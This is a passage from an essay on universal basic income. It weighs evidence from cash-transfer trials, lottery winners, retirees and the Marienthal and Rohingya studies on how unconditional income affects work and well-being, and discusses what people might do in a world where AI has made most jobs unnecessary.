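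A government needs to know how much a payment raises people's income after they change how much they work. People in the comparison group earned about $32,300 a year from jobs, self-employment and gig work, for about 1,575 hours, or roughly $20.50 an hour. Recipients worked 1.37 fewer hours a week, or 71 fewer a year, worth about $1,460 at that rate. They received $950 a month more than the comparison group, or $11,400 a year, so each extra dollar reduced their earnings by about 13 cents.

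| | Hours lost per year | Value at $20.50 an hour | Loss per dollar, from hours | Loss per dollar, from reported incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 71 | $1,460 | 13 cents | 16 cents |
| Recipient and partner, or whole household | 126 | $2,580 | 23 cents | 29 cents |

The last column gives the researchers' own estimates, which are based on annual income losses of $1,800 for the recipient and $3,300 for the household. Those losses include small falls in other income, such as benefits, and draw on employers' reports, which show a larger drop in work than the surveys do. The household figure is less certain because participants gave only one number for everybody's income, which the researchers had to adjust.

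Each dollar of cash raised a household's income by about 71 cents, because its members worked less and earned about 29 cents less. The state would also lose tax on those earnings. At a tax rate of 20 percent, each dollar it paid out would cost it another 6 cents or so in revenue.

American lottery winners cut their earnings by 52 cents for every extra dollar, according to a study cited in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026). The winners tend to have higher incomes than the people in the trial, where the better-off participants also cut back more. Poorer people seem to need the extra money too much to spend a large part of it on free time.

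### Thirty small American pilots

Corinth and Mayhew, of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, counted 122 American pilots that paid regular unconditional cash between 2017 and 2025. Thirty had randomly selected recipients and published employment results. On average, the share of recipients in work rose by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest pilots it fell by 3.2 points.

| Pilot | Recipients | Monthly payment | Change in share employed |
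|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | $1,000 for 12 months | −4 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | About $400 for 9 months | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | $1,000 for 36 months | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | 695 | About $450 for 24 months | −5 points |

The small pilots' results range from a fall in employment of 19 percentage points to a rise of 20, and much of that spread comes from their small samples. Half of the thirty had 151 recipients or fewer. If a pilot compares 150 recipients with 150 other people, and about half of each group would have jobs anyway, chance alone will put the groups at least 6 points apart about three times in ten. Such a pilot can easily miss a fall of 3 or 4 points, or show it as a rise. Gaps of 19 or 20 points are too large for chance alone, so they probably also reflect real differences between the pilots or flaws in their data.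 Many pilots lost track of participants. The average loss was 37 per cent where Corinth and Mayhew could calculate it, and 55 per cent in Los Angeles. Even a large pilot can give misleading results if the people who stop answering differ from those who stay.

The four large pilots deserve more weight, but they aren't conclusive. Weighting all thirty pilots by number of recipients changes the average to a fall of about 0.4 points, partly because a pilot in Denver with 402 recipients reported a 20-point rise.

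The older evidence is also becoming less settled. The United States ran four negative income tax experiments between 1968 and 1980, and Vivalt and colleagues list their faults, including participants who dropped out and others who misreported their incomes. *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* (Dolan, October 2026) describes a re-analysis of the North American experiments of that era, based on newly digitised archives. The re-analysis overturns the accepted account of how the experiments affected working hours, so older summaries of them are no longer safe to rely on.

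### Paying a whole community

The charity GiveDirectly paid entire villages in western Kenya, whereas recipients in the American and Finnish trials lived among people who got nothing. The Kenyan trial covered 295 villages and 14,474 households, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. Of these villages, 44 were assigned a monthly income for 12 years, 80 the same monthly sum for two years, 71 a single large payment, and 100 nothing.

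*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) found that after about two years, people in villages with a basic income worked as much in total as people in villages without one. They did less work for wages and more for themselves, and their villages had more businesses, with higher profits. This is typical of poor countries. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, reproduces an abstract covering 115 studies of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries, which reports that people worked more after receiving money. A farmer who cannot borrow may have the time and skill to run a shop but no money for stock, and cash removes that obstacle. Most American workers are not held back by the lack of a small sum of capital in this way.

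Alaska's dividend also reaches nearly everyone in a community, whether or not they work. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend. In their 2022 study, the dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They think recipients' spending created jobs in shops and restaurants, which offset any tendency to work less. Corinth and Mayhew also cite a 2018 study by Feinberg and Kuehn, who found that Alaskans did cut back. Their largest estimate was for married women, who would work 1.8 per cent less if the dividend raised income by 10 per cent.

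These community-wide payments are closer to a universal income than the American pilots are, but the sums were small. A single person in Alaska could not have given up a job because of the $1,606 paid in 2019. The money also came from oil in Alaska and from foreign donors in Kenya, rather than from the recipients themselves.

### How each side reads the same trial

Supporters of basic income say the American trial reduced work only slightly. UBI Works, a Canadian campaign group, compares the reduction to an extra 15-minute break each day. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports about eight fewer days of employment a year. Mureithi thinks the results undermine the claim that unconditional cash inevitably makes people unwilling to work. Critics can point to the 29 cents lost per dollar and to the lack of better jobs in return.

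Both descriptions are arithmetically right, but the 15-minute break gives a false picture. If about 4 in 100 recipients had no job because of the payment, and each would otherwise have worked 40 hours a week, the average would fall by 1.6 hours even if nobody else worked less. Vivalt and colleagues think this explains most or all of the fall. People in low-paid jobs often cannot choose their hours, and 44 per cent of participants with jobs at the start wanted to work more or less than they did.

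Sources also disagree about who cut back on work. UBI Works attributes most of the fall to single working parents, which would make it easier to defend as time for children. But in the September 2025 revision, the loss of income was much larger among participants with no children at home. *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning research institute, stresses education. Recipients in their twenties did seem to study more and to cut their work by more than older recipients did. But the gain in education was not statistically significant, and recipients as a whole did not earn more degrees.

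Campaigners also cite the small pilots. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* draws on several, including those in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California. Corinth and Mayhew report that employment rose by 17 percentage points in Cambridge and 10 in Oakland, but these pilots had only 130 and 300 recipients. A writer can use the same 30 trials to claim that employment rises, by averaging them, or that it falls, by looking only at the largest.

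The disagreement is partly about values. Vivalt and colleagues argue that recipients who gave up pay for free time showed how much that time matters to them. A critic may accept this and still object that taxpayers should not have to pay for it.

### What the trials cannot show

None of the American or Finnish recipients paid a tax to fund the payments. In the earlier example of five adults, the one earning $60,000 broke even and so had no income effect. The one earning $180,000 ended up $24,000 poorer, which is a reason to work more. The tax also gave both of them less incentive to work, because they kept less of each extra dollar they earned. A trial that pays only poor people with outside money cannot measure these effects. Finland's improvement in incentives would have been smaller if the government had raised wage taxes to pay for it.

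The payments were also temporary, and in theory people should respond much less to temporary payments than to permanent ones. A 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 would receive $36,000 from the American trial but $600,000 from the same payments for life. A careful planner would spread the $36,000 over a lifetime and hardly change anything now. Participants instead used nearly all of each payment as it came, to buy more or work less, so the response to a permanent payment may be closer to the trial's than theory implies. But a permanent payment could still reduce work more, because people who know the money will stop have a reason to stay in their trade, while a teenager who expected it for life might never enter one.

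There is some direct evidence from Kenya that the promise of future payments matters. After two years, villages promised 12 years of payments had received the same amount of money as villages promised two years, but the economic gains were noticeably smaller where payments were about to end.

Trials that pay scattered recipients cannot show how a universal payment would change an economy or its customs. If everyone in Dallas received $1,000 a month, employers might have to raise pay for unpleasant jobs, and people might think less badly of a neighbour who did not work. Nor has any trial paid an amount close to Musk's universal high income. The most generous American pilots paid $12,000 a year, and someone who received $60,000 would need a job far less.

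All the recent American pilots overlapped with the pandemic or its aftermath, but jobs were available most of the time. In the OpenResearch trial, the share of recipients with a job rose from 58 to 72 per cent, a slightly smaller rise than in the comparison group. The pilots therefore measure how many people choose not to work when they could. Corinth and Mayhew doubt that the results would carry over to an economy transformed by AI.

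### Fewer hours when machines do the work

The output a country loses when people work less depends on how much their work adds. If workers earn roughly what they add to output, the percentage loss is about the percentage fall in hours multiplied by the labour share. In the American trial, hours fell by 4.5 per cent.

| Labour share | Fall in output if everyone worked 4.5 per cent less |
|---|---|
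| 60% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 0.45% |
| 1% | 0.05% |

In the case at the bottom of the table, a country could replace the work lost to cash payments with a few more machines. Growiec and colleagues describe the human contribution as "inessential and replaceable" once AI can do every essential task alone. The objection that a universal income makes people idle would then be much weaker, because the payment would support people whose work nobody wanted to buy.

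But the objection does not weaken steadily as machines improve. In the models of Korinek and Suh and of Jones and Tonetti, a few tasks that still need people can limit the output of the whole economy, and the workers who do them receive most of its income. If those workers cut their hours by 4.5 per cent, output could fall by almost as much. A government that introduced a generous payment at that stage to help people who had lost their jobs would not want night nurses and electricians to quit as well. Their very high wages would give them a strong reason to stay, but the taxes that funded the payment would have to let them keep most of those wages.

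Once machines can also do the jobs that still need people, a government no longer has to worry about who stays at work. People may still miss having work that others need. The trials provide little evidence about this because most participants had jobs or could look for one.

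## Whether people would live well if no one needed their work

A universal income could replace a wage, but the social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job gives people much more than money. She called money the "manifest" function of employment because it is the reason people usually give for having a job. She thought jobs also have five "latent" functions, which nobody intends but which people need for their mental health. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) explains each one. The last column of the table lists where people might find the same things in a society without jobs.

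| Latent function | How a job provides it | Where else people might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Time structure | Working hours divide up the day, the week and the year | Lessons, religious services, training sessions |
| Social contact | People regularly meet others from outside the family | Clubs, neighbours, congregations |
| Collective purpose | People feel useful to others and part of something larger | Volunteering, politics, caring for someone |
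| Status | Others respect people who earn a living | Skill at a sport or craft, a role in a club |
| Activity | Somebody else sets goals that get people moving | Competitions, an allotment, a dog |

Jahoda accepted that hobbies and voluntary work could supply some of these things but doubted that they could fully replace a job. She thought most people drift into idleness unless someone else sets their goals and hours.

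### A village with nothing to do

Jahoda drew much of her theory from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in 1929. Nearly every family lost a job, and when researchers began work there at the end of 1931, only one family in five had anyone in regular employment.

In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel note that workers had long fought for more leisure, but call the leisure they got in Marienthal a "tragic gift". Men stood around in the street for hours. Villagers borrowed 49 per cent fewer books from the workers' library in 1931 than in 1929, although it had stopped charging for loans. One man, keeping a record of his day, wrote only "in the meantime midday comes around" for the end of his morning, and put down an hour for a shop three minutes from his home. The researchers, watching the main street from a hidden window, saw 46 of 68 men stop at least twice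 as they walked along it, compared with 5 of 32 women.

Many of the women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had a household to run and kept their sense of time. Most of them wanted to go back to the factory, even though working there had meant doing housework late into the night. One said that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

Marienthal is weaker evidence about a universal income than it seems, because its people were idle and poor at the same time. Families lived on about a quarter of normal wages, and more than half of those who recorded their meals ate meat only once a week. The researchers judged that 70 per cent of families were resigned, 23 per cent unbroken and 7 per cent broken. The unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, while the broken ones had between 19 and 25. Sixty people, mostly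 under 40 and probably among the most energetic, had also emigrated.

Jahoda went back to the village in late 1933, when a dictatorship she opposed was putting the unemployed to work. She supported the scheme anyway, because she thought only work of some kind could overcome the villagers' resignation.

### The same money with and without a job

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that separated the effects of work from those of income. It took place in the camps in Bangladesh where about 780,000 Rohingya settled after fleeing ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in 2017. Bangladesh bars the refugees from formal jobs, and only 11 per cent of the adults in the study had worked in the previous month.

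The researchers randomly divided 745 refugees into three groups. One group got an eight-week job walking around part of the camp and recording what the neighbours were doing, for about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. The second group received the same money for answering a weekly survey, and the third received a small fee for answering the same survey.

The researchers combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and other measures into one index. The job raised the index by 0.21 compared with the third group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which is too small to distinguish from chance. People with the job were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than the third group, felt ill less often, and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. After eight weeks, about two-thirds of them were willing to work another week without pay. Most of those also turned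 down an easier activity that paid about $2.50, as much as the average participant had in savings at the start.

This is much better evidence than Marienthal that work can help people in ways that money does not, but it gives less support to Jahoda's explanation. The job made people feel more valuable to their families, but Hussam and colleagues found little sign that company or service to the community mattered. The job also did not change how people spent the rest of the day. Of Jahoda's five functions, status fits these results best. The effect may also depend on local expectations. The refugees were socially conservative, and Hussam and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that the benefits were concentrated among men.

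The job took about seven and a half hours a week and existed only because researchers had created it, so governments could offer similar jobs even after machines had taken over the rest. But the refugees had no reason to think a machine could do their counting better. People who knew the state had invented their job to cheer them up might feel less valuable doing it.

The experiment lasted only eight weeks, and its participants had very little else to do. They spent about eight hours of a typical day on napping, sitting idle and other leisure, and 78 per cent were depressed at the start. The experiment therefore cannot show how someone with a comfortable income, a safe home and freedom to travel would cope without a job.

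### Lottery winners

Lottery winners come closer to that situation. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared players who had the same chances but won different amounts, so luck alone explained the difference in winnings.

Among Swedish lottery players, a prize of $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the gain showed no sign of fading. Winners' day-to-day happiness and mental health did not clearly improve. A prize of that size could pay about $6,000 a year for 20 years, so if the effect grows in proportion, an extra $12,000 a year would add about 0.14 points. This is a small gain compared with the hope that a universal income would transform lives, but these players had ordinary incomes and a welfare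 state, and the money would matter more to someone without either.

The results also contradict the popular story that sudden wealth ruins people, since winners spent the money slowly and cut back on work only modestly. *Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009) found that fewer than 12 per cent of Swedish winners quit their jobs, while 62 per cent kept working without taking full-time unpaid leave or shortening their hours. The American winners mentioned earlier cut back more sharply.

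Both sides can use the evidence from lottery winners. Many people keep working when they need the money less, which suggests that they value something else about their jobs, though they may also fear that the money will run out. But lottery winners can choose whether to work because employers will still pay them, and after AGI, people who wanted to keep their jobs might not have that choice.

### Retired people

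Retired people are the largest group who live on a regular income without needing a job. Paul and colleagues combined the results of many earlier studies and found that retired people lacked the five latent functions almost as much as unemployed people did, though they were not as short of money. If people need those functions as much as Jahoda thought, retirement should be nearly as bad for them as unemployment.

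*Does retirement trigger depressive symptoms?* (Odone, Gianfredi and colleagues, 2021) pooled 41 studies covering 557,111 people and found that, on average, retirement reduced the risk of depression by nearly 20 per cent. The result held when the analysis included only good studies that followed people over time. But while fifteen of the 41 studies linked retirement to less depression, six linked it to more, and twenty found no clear effect.

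The evidence on life satisfaction is similarly mixed. *Paradox of life after work* (Ugwu, Ajele and Idemudia, 2024) reviewed 19 studies, of which 47 per cent reported a negative relationship with retirement and 32 per cent a positive one. *Wellbeing and Retirement in Europe* reports a small to moderate positive relationship overall. In *Retirement as risk or relief?*, life satisfaction rose slightly after retirement, by 0.04 on the study's scale, but the effect on mental health varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.13. If changes in satisfaction followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, nearly four in ten people became less satisfied.

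Much of the variation seems to depend on whether people chose to stop working. *The Impact of Retirement on Happiness and Loneliness in Poland* describes earlier research that links involuntary retirement to loneliness and lower life satisfaction. This suggests that people could fare badly if machines push them out of work before they want to leave.

Retirement also differs from a workless society in that most retired people can look back on a career and regard their pension as earned. A 20-year-old who expected never to have a job could do neither. But that 20-year-old would probably be healthier than a pensioner, and would have friends who were also free during the day.

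### Why unemployment may be a poor guide

Society expects unemployed people to have a job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, tested how much that expectation matters by following Germans from working age into retirement between 1984 and 2009. When a long-term unemployed person retires, their income and daily life stay about the same, but nobody expects them to look for work any more.

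Employed people were about as satisfied with life after retirement as before, on average, while long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied. Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) quotes a summary that puts their gain at about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That is roughly the effect of winning $400,000 by the Swedish estimate, though comparing surveys from two countries is rough at best.

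Hetschko and colleagues cite other evidence that supports the same conclusion. In Britain, the gap in wellbeing between people with and without jobs narrows where local unemployment is higher. In Switzerland, the gap is smaller where the work ethic seems weaker, judging by voters' lower support for cuts to unemployment benefits. Long-term unemployed Germans had about as many good and bad moments in a day as people with jobs, because they spent more time on things they enjoyed. But they were much less satisfied with their lives as a whole.

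If nearly everyone stopped working, much of the shame of being out of work would probably fade. A universal income might help, since everyone would receive it and nobody would have to prove that they had failed to find a job. But the shame could last for years while most people still had jobs. It could also persist in a milder form if people knew that some workers, such as night nurses and electricians, were still essential.

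Removing the stigma would not restore the other things a job provides. *The need for work*, which tested Jahoda's theory on 998 Germans, compared employees with students, homemakers and retired people. Status did not differ clearly between employees and the others, but employees, including unskilled manual workers, reported more structure, company, shared purpose and activity. Among the groups Paul and colleagues compared, students came closest to employees, and the gap for homemakers was too uncertain to count as a difference. People can evidently get much of what Jahoda described from a university or a household, where they also have obligations they did not set themselves, such as taking an exam or feeding a child.

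### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In his 1930 essay, Keynes predicted that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off within a hundred years, provided there were no major wars and no large rise in population. He feared something like a general "nervous breakdown" as people lost habits acquired over countless generations. He thought that most people would still need some work to be contented, and he suggested sharing out what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

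Keynes was right about income, even though a world war and rapid population growth followed his prediction. American output per person is now about seven times what it was in 1930. But Americans work an average of 1,760 hours a year, or 34 a week, more than twice what he expected. Germans work about 1,340 hours a year, or 26 a week, so how far hours fall depends partly on national laws and habits.

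Economists have offered several explanations, many of them in *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), a collection edited by Lorenzo Pecchi and Gustavo Piga:

- Higher pay makes an hour of free time more expensive. Someone who earns $10 an hour gives up $10 by stopping early, while someone who earns $70 gives up $70.
- People want things that did not exist in 1930, such as foreign holidays and heart surgery.
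- People want to live as well as their neighbours. Keynes himself thought the desire to feel superior to others might be insatiable, but he expected it to matter less than it has.
- The gains went disproportionately to the rich, so many workers could not afford to cut their hours as much as the average suggests.
- Some jobs became more interesting, and people in them often work long hours by choice.

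People have also taken much of their extra leisure before they start work and after they retire. Someone who works 1,760 hours a year from age 22 to 64 and dies at 84 works an average of about 22 hours a week from 18 onwards.

These explanations would not all apply after AGI. If wages collapsed, people would lose almost no income by taking an hour off, and nobody could keep up with the neighbours by working overtime. Keynes imagined people gradually choosing more leisure as they grew richer, with enough work left for everyone to do about fifteen hours a week. AGI could impose leisure on people who would prefer to work those hours.

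### Games and a solved world

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, welcomes the end of paid work in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that most jobs are bad for people, because employers control their time, the rewards are unequal and work crowds out the rest of life. He is less optimistic about automation outside work, because if machines make discoveries and solve moral and political problems, people lose the chance to achieve anything that matters beyond themselves.

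Danaher considers whether people could keep up with machines by merging with them, but prefers what he calls a virtual utopia. This is a life built around activities with low stakes for the outside world, above all games, whether or not they take place in computer simulations. He borrows Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but the point is to use a club. Players can still develop skill, judgement and friendships, even if a machine plays better.

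One objection to a life spent playing games is that it is not real. Danaher replies that a chess player's effort, improvement and friends are real, even though the king and queen are pretend. This is convincing for individual pastimes but harder to accept for a whole life. Suits himself had doubts. At the end of *The Grasshopper* (1978), his character imagines players who cannot bear the thought that their lives are only games, and who persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than those built by machines.

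In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further and supposes that technology can do everything better than people can, including what they now do for themselves. People without jobs might plan to get fit, furnish a home or learn a language. But a pill could make them fit, an AI could choose furniture they would like more than what they would pick themselves, and a device might put the language directly into their brains. Bostrom distinguishes losing jobs from this deeper redundancy, in which leisure activities also lose much of their point.

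He still thinks a good life would be possible. People could feel intense pleasure and have rich experiences of beauty or understanding. They could set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, such as climbing a mountain on foot. Some goals would require a particular person. If a woman wants her brother to speak at her wedding, a better speech by a machine would not satisfy her. Honouring one's ancestors and keeping a promise are similar. These purposes seem more robust than challenges people set themselves, because another person cares who carries them out.

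### Being needed

Critics answer that people want others to depend on them. Bryson (2025), in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, argues that people like being paid partly because it means somebody relies on their skill, which makes them more secure and ties a community together. She would rather raise minimum wages than introduce a basic income, so that more people can afford to hire one another. She also worries that tyrants would find unneeded people expendable, but the loss of mutual reliance would matter even under a kind government. In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog similarly argue that work lets people pursue excellence, contribute to society, belong to a community and gain recognition, and that paid jobs are at present an especially good place to find all four.

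A game cannot easily replace this kind of contribution, because a patient may die if a nurse misses a shift, while a team is merely disappointed if its goalkeeper misses a match. Critics can reasonably regret the loss of the nurse's role, but it would be perverse to withhold a better treatment so that nurses could feel needed. Most employees are also less necessary than the nurse, since their employer could replace them within a few weeks.

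Amodei ranks meaning above income but doubts that policy can supply it. Anthropic writes both that "there is dignity in work" and that people "are more than their jobs". Amodei adds to his example of chess players that others still revere them, but only a few people can win that kind of admiration, so champions are a poor model for everyone. The stronger reply is that millions already find their main purpose in family, faith, sport or art without excelling at any of them. More capable machines need not take that purpose away, since a child wants a particular parent at the school play and a congregation gains nothing by having a machine pray for it.

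These purposes partly depend on work. In the refugee camp, having a job made people feel more valuable to their own families. In Marienthal, the football and wrestling clubs closed when the factory did, and the theatre club put on only four productions in 1929. But both sports clubs reopened within about a year, and the theatre club put on ten productions in 1930, although its manager said the actors had lost their enthusiasm. The wrestlers could no longer find a heavyweight because people were eating too little, a hardship that a universal income would have prevented.

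Governments also have more influence over people's sense of meaning than Amodei's remark suggests. They decide when schools open, whether a town has a sports hall, and who counts as retired. The unemployed Germans became more satisfied once they counted as retired and nobody expected them to work, though their income and their days had hardly changed. A payment described as relief for people who had failed to find jobs would probably preserve the shame of unemployment, even if it were worth as much as a universal dividend.
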